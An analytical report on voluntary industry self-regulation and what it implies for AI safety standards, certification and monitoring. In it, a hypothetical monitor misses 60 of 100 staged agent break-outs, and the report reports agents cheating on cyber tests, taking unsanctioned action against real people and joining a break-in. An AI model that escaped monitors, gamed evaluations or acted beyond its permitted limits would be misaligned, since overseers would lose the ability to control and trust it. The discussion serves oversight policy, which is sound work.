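In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

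American members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency response. The codes listed things to do rather than results to reach. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

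The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what members did. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, which is about one in ten of the facilities called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after the association introduced reviews by industry peers, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share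 the required information.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test the programme because US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size making similar products.

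In 1990 the members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members, as adverse selection predicts. But the association was much older than the programme, so many members had joined for other reasons. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

King and Lenox's results on improvement are more damaging for the programme. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction was about 11 percentage points higher than in the late 1980s, while members' rate was only about 2 points higher. Members' emissions relative to their sector also improved more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They were therefore fairly confident that membership did not speed up improvement,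 but much less confident that membership slowed it down.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

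Companies may also have joined because their plants were unusually hard to clean up, which would make a simple comparison unfair to the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by predicting whether a company would join partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, political pressure in New Jersey might push Dow Chemical to join, but it would not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. By using only the part of the decision explained by conditions at other plants, they could compare plants in the programme with statistically similar plants outside it.

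An early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The final version, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised total pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel out almost four years of the decline.

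The change between the two versions is a reason not to rely much on the exact figure. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one of a company's plants doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the others, which is doubtful for a company like Dow. Still, neither version shows any sign of the substantial reduction in pollution that the programme had promised.

Membership may even have reduced official scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. The difference was too small to lower a facility's overall chance of an inspection. Planned inspections don't depend on a facility's recent performance, so inspectors seem to have given members some credit just for belonging.

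### Fewer accidents, at least at first

The programme's record on accidents is better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. They again used pollution-related regulatory pressure to account for companies' choice to join, and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though even that reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

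The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of four, which is a large gap. The researchers also estimated that accidents involving process safety or breaches of the programme's codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of only three for accidents overall. Membership probably reduced accidents in those years, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Li and colleagues found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and the first members, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

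The programme, which had no penalties, prevented accidents but not pollution, probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. A company that learns how to prevent explosions will want to use the knowledge even if nobody checks. The same may be true in AI. Developers have their own reasons to stop an agent from deleting their code, but weaker reasons to spend money on preventing unlikely harm to strangers.

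### Certification becomes compulsory

In 2002 the association approved a requirement for outside certification. When a newspaper reported Lenox's findings that autumn, the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005, accredited auditing firms had to examine every member's headquarters and facilities. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and then renew their certification every three years.

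Two studies found no measurable benefit from certification, although it looks like the remedy that critics had asked for. The studies tested whether the gap between members and non-members changed after 2005. If members' emissions fell from 100 tonnes to 80 while non-members' fell from 60 to 40, for example, this method would show no benefit from certification, because both groups improved by 20 tonnes.

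Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made this comparison for emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made it for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither study found a statistically significant effect, even after accounting for companies' choice to join. Both could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

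One likely explanation is that the auditors were certifying management processes, not emissions levels. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, an earlier draft) explains that members had to have processes for setting, reviewing and meeting environmental goals, but the scheme did not prescribe a level of emissions. A plant with modest goals and orderly records could therefore pass. Auditors under the Accord would face the same limitation.

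The law also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so there may have been little left for certification to improve. Certified management systems have a better record elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues single out two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, as the most systematic, and both found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than others. The results for Responsible Care therefore show only that adding an outside auditor to a weak code may change very little, not that certification is useless.

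### The nuclear industry inspects itself

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential panel recommended that the nuclear industry set up a body to raise its own standards. The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities that owned the reactors joined voluntarily and funded it.

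Nuclear operators had a strong motive to police each other, because other power stations could replace theirs and the public could decide after another accident to do without reactors altogether. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) contrasts this with banking, where failures hurt the industry less because people consider it essential. If governments come to consider AI essential too, AI companies will have less reason to police each other.

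INPO wrote safety criteria for all plants and sent teams to inspect them, at first every year, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, thinks the system worked for several reasons. The teams included experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who knew where problems tend to go unnoticed. They wrote their findings in blunt language, gave each plant a numerical grade and followed up on the problems they found. INPO also briefed chief executives directly, so plant managers could not hide bad results from them.

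A poor grade could also raise the plant's insurance rates. Jack Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners effectively insure each other. If he is right, plants had little real choice about joining INPO.

INPO kept its grades confidential. This probably made staff more willing to admit mistakes, and it let inspectors be harsh without causing a public scandal. But people living near a reactor could not read its grade, and independent researchers could not easily check whether the grades were accurate.

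In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Rees concluded that it had transformed safety in the nuclear industry. According to King and Lenox, Rees also found important differences between INPO and Responsible Care. INPO had fewer companies to deal with, and they competed less because the government regulated the electricity business. INPO also had the backing of the government's nuclear regulator, the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, which the NRC could then inspect itself. In one of these cases, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

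Rees's study is good evidence of how INPO put pressure on utilities, because he followed the institution in detail, but it can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost all companies tend to join a scheme at the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The accident at Three Mile Island also frightened managers and regulators into making changes they might have made without INPO.

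The industry's later record doesn't settle the matter either. Taylor and Wolak report that American reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. But the rise began before INPO existed, and output measures reliability more directly than safety. Taylor and Wolak also note that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island.

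About 100 reactors running for 32 years gives some 3,200 reactor-years. At the crude worldwide rate of one severely damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of no reactor being severely damaged in that time is about 45%. The clean record is encouraging, but an industry with average safety could have had it by luck.

It is unclear how well the model would transfer to AI. There are few leading AI developers, as there were few nuclear utilities, but they compete fiercely. An inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn commercially valuable information at Anthropic. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a body like INPO for the oil industry, and its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. *Reason*, by contrast, had described INPO as the prototype of a system that could replace the NRC. INPO has never operated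 without the NRC, so there is no evidence that it would have worked alone.

### Who pays the auditor? The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. The auditor measures the factory's pollution and reports to the state regulator, which can order the factory to close. In the usual arrangement, the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

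Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They split the plants into two groups at random. Plants in the comparison group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
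- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. These "back-checks" showed whether an auditor had reported honestly.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were more accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

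Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the group with reformed audits compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. Both groups faced the same legal limits, and plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so the reform is by far the most likely cause. None of the studies of Responsible Care or INPO can support a causal claim this strong.

The researchers changed auditors' assignment, pay and back-checks together, so the experiment doesn't show which change had the largest effect, or whether random assignment would have helped without back-checks. The audits were also compulsory, so the results don't show whether companies would volunteer for such a system. An AI model's tendency to misbehave is also much harder to measure a second time than particles in smoke.

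### Which conditions made the difference?

The table compares the three schemes, with separate rows where the rules changed.

| Scheme | What inspectors compared members with | Who inspected | Who paid the inspector | Cost of a bad result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The member's own goals | The member; industry peers from 1996 | No outside auditor required | Embarrassment | No sign of lower pollution; probably fewer accidents at first |
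| Responsible Care from 2005 | Requirements for a management system | Accredited auditors | The member | Possible loss of certification | No measurable effect of certification |
| INPO | Common safety criteria | INPO staff and people from rival utilities | All members jointly | Dearer insurance, pressure from peers, action by the NRC | Probably better safety, but no comparison group |
| Gujarat, usual audits | Legal pollution limits | Private auditors | The plant | Action by the regulator | Widespread false reports |
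| Gujarat, reformed audits | The same limits | Private auditors, assigned at random | A central fund | Action by the regulator | 80% fewer false reports; less pollution |

A defined measure of performance helps, but it is not enough. Gujarat's usual audits used precise legal limits, yet most of the plants that broke the limit for particles still passed. The American government's 33/50 programme of the 1990s had numerical targets for cutting toxic chemicals, but the studies that Vidovic and colleagues review disagree about whether it worked. A measure isn't always necessary either, since Responsible Care probably reduced accidents without any common target. A measure matters most where companies would rather not act, because without one an inspector can't show that they have failed.

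Schemes that brought in outsiders have a similar record. The certified version of Responsible Care and the usual audits in Gujarat both used outsiders, and neither did well. King and Lenox argue for "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. The engineers INPO borrowed from other utilities certainly knew enough. They were not entirely neutral, but each of their employers stood to lose if another utility's reactor melted down. INPO is the only example that supports inspection by rivals, and inspection there depended on this shared risk.

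The strongest single study, the Gujarat experiment, supports separating auditors from the companies they audit. INPO had a similar separation, since the utilities funded it together and no plant hired its own inspectors. The Accord's published terms don't stop an AI company from choosing and paying its own outside auditor, as companies did in Gujarat's usual audits. AI auditors may have more of a reputation to protect than Gujarat's auditors did, but some of their work should still be back-checked.

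The evidence that voluntary schemes need penalties for failure is limited. King and Lenox offer this as a hypothesis, based on comparing Responsible Care with INPO, and the two schemes differed in many other ways. The Gujarat experiment didn't test the effect of penalties, because plants in both groups faced the same regulator and the same possible penalties. Still, it is hard to see why a factory would spend money on cleaner chimneys after an honest audit if it faced no penalty. No American chemical company lost its membership under the early Responsible Care programme, so nobody knows whether a credible threat of expulsion would have been enough.

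Both of the more successful arrangements were backed by a regulator that received information from the scheme. The NRC acted at least once on what INPO told it, and Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' reports. Regulators also inspected American chemical plants and could penalise companies for breaking the law, but no regulator acted on breaches of the voluntary code. A regulator that sees only a company's membership certificate may do worse than one that receives nothing from the scheme, because it may inspect the company less.

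## Which standards for AI exist, and what does meeting one show?

A company can get a certificate for the way it manages AI, but not one showing that its frontier model is safe enough, because no recognised standards body appears to have set a level of safety for such models. Most existing standards define terms or describe how an organisation should run its processes, so an auditor could honestly certify a well-organised company whose safeguards work badly.

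### Four kinds of standard

People agree that frontier AI needs standards more readily than they agree on what a standard is, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out. For the garage's tank of compressed air, there could be four kinds:

- A vocabulary standard would define "relief valve" and "open".
- A management-system standard would set out how the garage has to organise its safety work, for example by putting someone in charge of the valve and keeping inspection records.
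- A test-method standard would describe how to raise the pressure and read the gauge.
- A performance limit would require the valve to open between 9.7 and 10.3 bar.

A garage could use the right terms, keep perfect records and follow the test procedure exactly, and still fail the performance limit because its valve opens at 14 bar.

| Document | Kind | Status | What a company can show for it |
|---|---|---|---|
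| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Published July 2022 | Consistent use of terms |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing risk | Published February 2023 | Its own statement that it follows the guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Published December 2023; auditors issue certificates | A certificate for the management system |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance on managing risk | Version 1.0 published January 2023 | Its own statement |
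| European standards for the AI Act | Mostly management systems and technical requirements for "high-risk" systems | First draft out for comment October 2025; target for the set, end of 2026 | Presumed compliance with parts of the Act, once the EU has accepted a standard |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Risk management, with some rules on testing | Published July 2025 | A signature, and reports to the EU's AI Office |
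| AIUC-1 | Management requirements and product tests | Reviewed every quarter | A certificate for one AI product |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, four months before ChatGPT came out. The vocabulary has no entry for "frontier model", the term that determines which models the Accord covers.

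"Risk" has more than one official meaning. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general guidance, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, so a company could list a late product launch as a risk. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A company following ISO/IEC 23894 should consider effects on people and society, but it could still spend most of its effort on risks to itself.

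ISO/IEC 42001 is the document that most often leads to a certificate. It has 38 controls under nine objectives, and certificates last three years with annual checks, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a guide by the compliance vendor Nexurion. The auditor certifies the management system, "not a model, not a product". The company chooses the scope of the certificate and declares which controls apply. It could have the team behind its customer chatbot certified and leave out the researchers who train its next model, so a reader has to check the scope to see what the certificate covers.

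The NIST framework divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to choose its own measurements. Nobody certifies companies against it, so a small company can adopt it easily. NIST never presented it as a safety test.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act. The standards mainly cover systems the Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. They may eventually include useful test methods, but a developer won't be able to use the standards to determine whether its frontier model is too good at hacking.

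Test methods for frontier models are at an earlier stage. NIST's AI consortium has a task group working on a "zero draft" about testing and evaluation, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). A zero draft is a first text that NIST gives a standards body to work from. An international network of government testing institutes has also begun to publish shared advice. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), testers should establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, start with light tests, and state the limits of their findings.

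Two institutes could follow this sensible advice and still get different results. AISI found that a model's measured ability changes when testers raise the limit on its computing power. It also found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. An institute that allows more computing power could report a higher score for the same model, and one that misses the cheating could mistake it for skill. A common performance limit would therefore be of little use without a common test method that addresses both problems.

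### What the EU code asks a company to do

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice covers frontier models in more detail than the other documents do. Signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which has to be "state-of-the-art". As METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out, the code defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". That is a demanding standard, but it would be hard to prove that a company had missed it, since experts disagree about where the forefront is. The company then works through the following steps for each model:

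1. It identifies systemic risks. Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for others that its model might pose, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, but it can also be a description in words.
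3. It sets acceptance criteria. The company defines measurable tiers of risk, based at least on the model's capabilities, and explains why it would accept the risk at each tier. It has to leave a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
4. It applies safeguards, both against misuse and misbehaviour and against theft of the model's weights. The safeguards against misuse have to withstand people who try to get around them.
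5. It reports. The company sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and notifies it of serious incidents.

The code's eighth commitment also requires signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025).

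Under the code, a company must report to the AI Office by a fixed deadline if its model was involved in a serious incident. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. But the company itself decides what probability of a disaster it will accept, what test score marks the start of a tier, how wide the safety margin should be and how often a safeguard may fail.

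Suppose two companies give their models the same test of hacking ability, and both models score 70%. One company has to add safeguards because it set its tier at 60%, while the other set its tier at 80% and can release its model as it is. Both could comply with the code if they justified their tiers.

Each company that signs the code chooses its own tier, much as each company set its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments. The code is an improvement because companies have to explain their reasoning to a regulator, which can compare the explanations and ask why one company's tier is so much higher than another's. The drafters would also probably have struggled to defend any single figure in July 2025. However, a customer who knows only that a company signed the code can't tell which tier it chose.

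### A monitor that misses 60 break-outs in 100

The differences between these standards are easier to see with a single requirement, such as "monitor the model for dangerous behaviour". Larkspur, the invented company whose red-teaming was open to two readings, now runs AI agents that write software. Another AI model monitors their actions and alerts staff when an agent seems to be leaving its permitted area. Larkspur's engineers test the monitor by staging 100 break-outs, and it detects 40.

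Larkspur could probably still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. One of the standard's controls requires an organisation to define how it will operate an AI system, including how it will monitor performance. The auditor would want to see the monitoring plan, the name of the person in charge, the records of alerts and evidence that managers review them. Larkspur chooses what to measure and sets its own target. It would have beaten a target of 30%, and if it had aimed for 90%, it could still pass by recording the shortfall and working on a remedy.

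Under the EU code, Larkspur would have to do more. If it relies on the monitor to keep a risk acceptable, it has to test whether the monitor works as planned and whether an agent could evade or disable it. It then has to include the results in its report to the AI Office. In many cases an independent evaluator also has to test the model, unless an exception applies, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The code sets no minimum detection rate, so Larkspur could argue that 40% is enough because its agents have no internet access, and the AI Office would have to judge that argument.

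AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also offers insurance for them. arc42's *AIUC-1* warns that it is a commercial initiative of one small company. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas independent accreditation bodies approve those who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC lists contributors from Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Stanford, which suggests expertise but doesn't show that any of these organizations has endorsed the standard.

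The evidence for AIUC-1 comes more directly from the product. Sensiba, a firm that carries out these audits, says they combine a governance review with technical evaluation and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. If Larkspur's agent broke out during those tests and the monitor missed it, the weak monitor would count against Larkspur. But if the agent refused every malicious request, the testers might learn little about the monitor. They could also miss an agent that breaks out unprompted, which is the failure the monitor is meant to catch.

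So a company with a weak monitor could plausibly pass all three. ISO/IEC 42001 lets it set its own target, the EU code lets it argue that other safeguards make up for the weakness, and the AIUC-1 tests may not test the monitor. The EU code is the most likely of the three to make the company disclose the 40% to someone outside, and AIUC-1 is the most likely to reveal a failure the company had not found. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a company that sells customer-service agents, calls the certificate "an assurance mechanism, not a blanket guarantee", which seems fair.

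A reasonable argument for leaving out a minimum detection rate is that the same monitor could be adequate in one setting but not in another. If an agent needs only one unnoticed action to do serious damage, a monitor that catches 40% of such actions is poor. But if the agent has to take five suspicious steps in a row, and the monitor has an independent 40% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

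Measurement is also difficult. AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) says the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood", and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Whether a company met a fixed detection rate would also depend heavily on which break-outs the testers staged. These are good reasons not to set a universal figure yet, but a company should still publish its own figure together with the test that produced it.

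### New guidance from Washington and London

The guidance that deals most directly with weak monitors is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency). It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including validating and securing the monitors themselves.

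For Larkspur, that would mean having people and AI systems attack the monitor before relying on it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes further steps. Operators should plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has reached somewhere it shouldn't. They should have a policy for shutting agents down if the monitor fails or someone tampers with it. After an incident, they should check that the monitor, the logs and the shutdown mechanism work before restarting. An auditor could test a company against most of this, but the agencies set no detection rate and nobody issues a certificate.

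The document also defines an "SI control incident" as significant actions that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker, and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set. SI stands for super intelligence, the official American term since September. The definitions section covers "SI agents" but doesn't explain what makes a system super intelligent. A developer would therefore have to work out whether the practices apply to it from the stated audience, which is organisations whose agents do long tasks with little supervision.

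The same renaming turned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is meant to help industry develop voluntary standards and to test models for demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

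Those tasks could conflict. Other countries might adopt an American test method because it is good, but they have less reason to trust a standard written by people who are supposed to secure American dominance. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) reported that Britain and Canada, which both signed the Paris Call, agreed in October to work on interoperable AI security standards that each could recognise.

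Britain's AISI has taken a more tentative approach. It hopes to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and it is not seeking to impose requirements. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which AISI published on 12 October 2026, argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge while a company is still developing a model. It treats technical practices and controls for these risks as the most urgent need.

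AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This is why development and testing need attention. A standard that applied only from a model's release would have missed an incident like this. The EU code covers some of the period before release, but many product certificates do not.

Starting with best practice leaves companies room to experiment with safeguards and tests before a committee fixes them in a standard. But best practice may remain a set of recommendations that companies adopt selectively. AISI will need to show which practices it has tested and what the results were. Otherwise, a later standards committee will have little to rely on except expert opinion.

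### Industry writes its own specifications

Much of the remaining work is turning broad requirements into specific checks. For example, a management standard might require a company to monitor its AI system, while a detailed specification could require it to stage 200 break-outs from a published list and record how many the monitor detected.

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced in June 2026, plans to write AI specifications. Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation To Standardize Assessment Frameworks* describes two planned layers, one for requirements and guidance and one to help assessors check them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Arm, Mastercard and Siemens are among the companies that joined, according to BrianFagioli's *Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Back Linux Foundation's Appia AI Standards Initiative*. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards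 for advanced AI* presents the effort as a way to translate international standards into practical assessments.

The members hope to reuse evidence along the supply chain. A bank that buys a chatbot from a small company could rely on tests that OpenAI had run on the underlying model, instead of paying for new ones. That would save money and might make good testing affordable for smaller firms. But if the original test was poor, the mistake would affect every product that relied on it. The chatbot's maker might also have changed the model's behaviour since the test.

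So far most claims about Appia's benefits come from its members. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, for instance, the head of the insurance company Armilla AI predicts that a common basis for proof will let underwriters price AI risk. That would be valuable, because an insurer loses money when it believes a worthless certificate. But underwriters would need data on how often certified systems cause losses compared with uncertified ones, which a new specification can't supply. Several of the companies that will help write the specifications will also have to meet them. These companies know the technology well but have a reason to avoid tests they would fail.

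The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC have announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering "a promising step" and highlights its quarterly retesting of AI agents. Her firm sells AI assurance, as disclosed in the article, so she has an interest in the market's success.

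Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 fills a gap. A SOC 2 report could show that Larkspur controls who can change its monitor, but would not normally show whether Larkspur's agents try to break out. AIUC-1 tests the agents, and its retesting every three months suits frequently changed software better than a yearly audit. Still, the two together would mostly give a customer evidence about a particular product and the company running it. AIUC-1 has a category on catastrophic misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but a certificate for a customer-service agent is weak evidence about what the underlying frontier model could do without that agent's safeguards.

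### Can standards keep up with the models?

ISO estimates that a typical standard takes about three years to develop. The Commission wanted the European standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In October 2025, they were aiming for the end of 2026, more than three and a half years after the Commission's original request.

Models change much faster than standards are drafted. Seven months passed between the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity and the first that it rated Critical. AISI found that, in a narrow set of cyber tasks, the length of task a model can complete on its own has been doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold during a three-year drafting process. A committee that set a performance limit at the start would probably find it irrelevant by the end.

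A standard can also be set too early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and finds that frontier companies' practices often fit poorly with established risk management. A committee could choose a test because it is the easiest to agree on, and companies would then spend years working to pass it even if it measured risk poorly.

Supporters of short, versioned specifications reply that slow drafting is a choice. The evidence gives them some support:

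| Document | Start and finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US key practices on incidents | Workshop in May 2026, version 1.0 in October 2026 | 5 months |
| EU code of practice | First meeting in September 2024, final text in July 2025 | Just over 9 months |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Request for comments in July 2021, version 1.0 in January 2023 | 18 months |
| European standards for the AI Act | Request in May 2023, target at the end of 2026 | More than 3½ years |

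AIUC-1 changes faster than any of these. It is reviewed every quarter, and a January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Mindgard.

The comparison makes the faster documents look somewhat better than they should, because they leave more undecided. The American agencies set no detection rates. The drafters of the EU code left companies to set the hardest numbers, and still finished more than two months after the AI Act's deadline. AIUC can revise its standard quickly partly because it doesn't need dozens of national delegations to agree. Delegations slow the work, but they also make it harder for one company to weaken a test that its product has just failed.

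Frequent revision creates a problem for customers because two products with the same logo might have met different requirements. If an agent passed in January and an important test was added in April, the older certificate doesn't show whether the agent would pass that test. The certificate would at least have to show the version of the standard and the date.

AI standards would probably work best if some parts were updated slowly and others quickly. Terms, responsibilities and record-keeping change slowly, so ISO can take three years over them without much harm. Lists of attacks and pass marks go out of date quickly and could go in separate documents with version numbers, much as the FAA keeps its guidance separate from the regulation. AI test developers could also keep some old tasks in each new version, so that a buyer can compare a score from January with one from October.

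## What would a common vocabulary for AI risk have to contain?

A common vocabulary for AI risk would have to name each risk and specify what counts as a case, how to count cases, and how many are too many. An auditor needs all of this to check whether a company has kept a promise. Good lists of AI risks already exist, but a standards committee could justify spending years on definitions if they included these other details.

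### What a list of risks is good for

The AI Risk Repository, a public database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from existing lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). Their searches found 17,288 articles, and they screened 7,945 before their software predicted that the rest would add little. They read 91 in full, kept 43, and later added 31 documents that experts suggested. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, up from just over 1,600 from 65 documents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

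The team sorted the risks by cause and by effect. For causes, it recorded whether a human or an AI system brought about the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. For effects, it used seven domains, such as misinformation, malicious actors, and failures of the AI system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* briefly describes each of the domains' 24 subdomains.

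A company can use such a list to check for risks it has overlooked. For example, only 7% of the documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a single break-in. A company can also use the list to find words with two meanings. "Privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or it can mean freedom from government surveillance, so two companies that both promise to protect it might be promising unrelated things.

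Even the repository's own numbering differs between its paper and its website. The paper lists cyber attacks and weapons as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, while the website reverses the two, so "a 4.2 incident" could mean either a scam or a bioweapon.

The bigger limitation is that a list of risks doesn't show when a company has exceeded an acceptable level of risk. A model that helped with one minor cyber attack belongs under the same entry as one that helped with a thousand. It also isn't always clear which entry a case belongs under. The July break-in could go under cyber attacks, AI systems that pursue their own goals, or dangerous capabilities.

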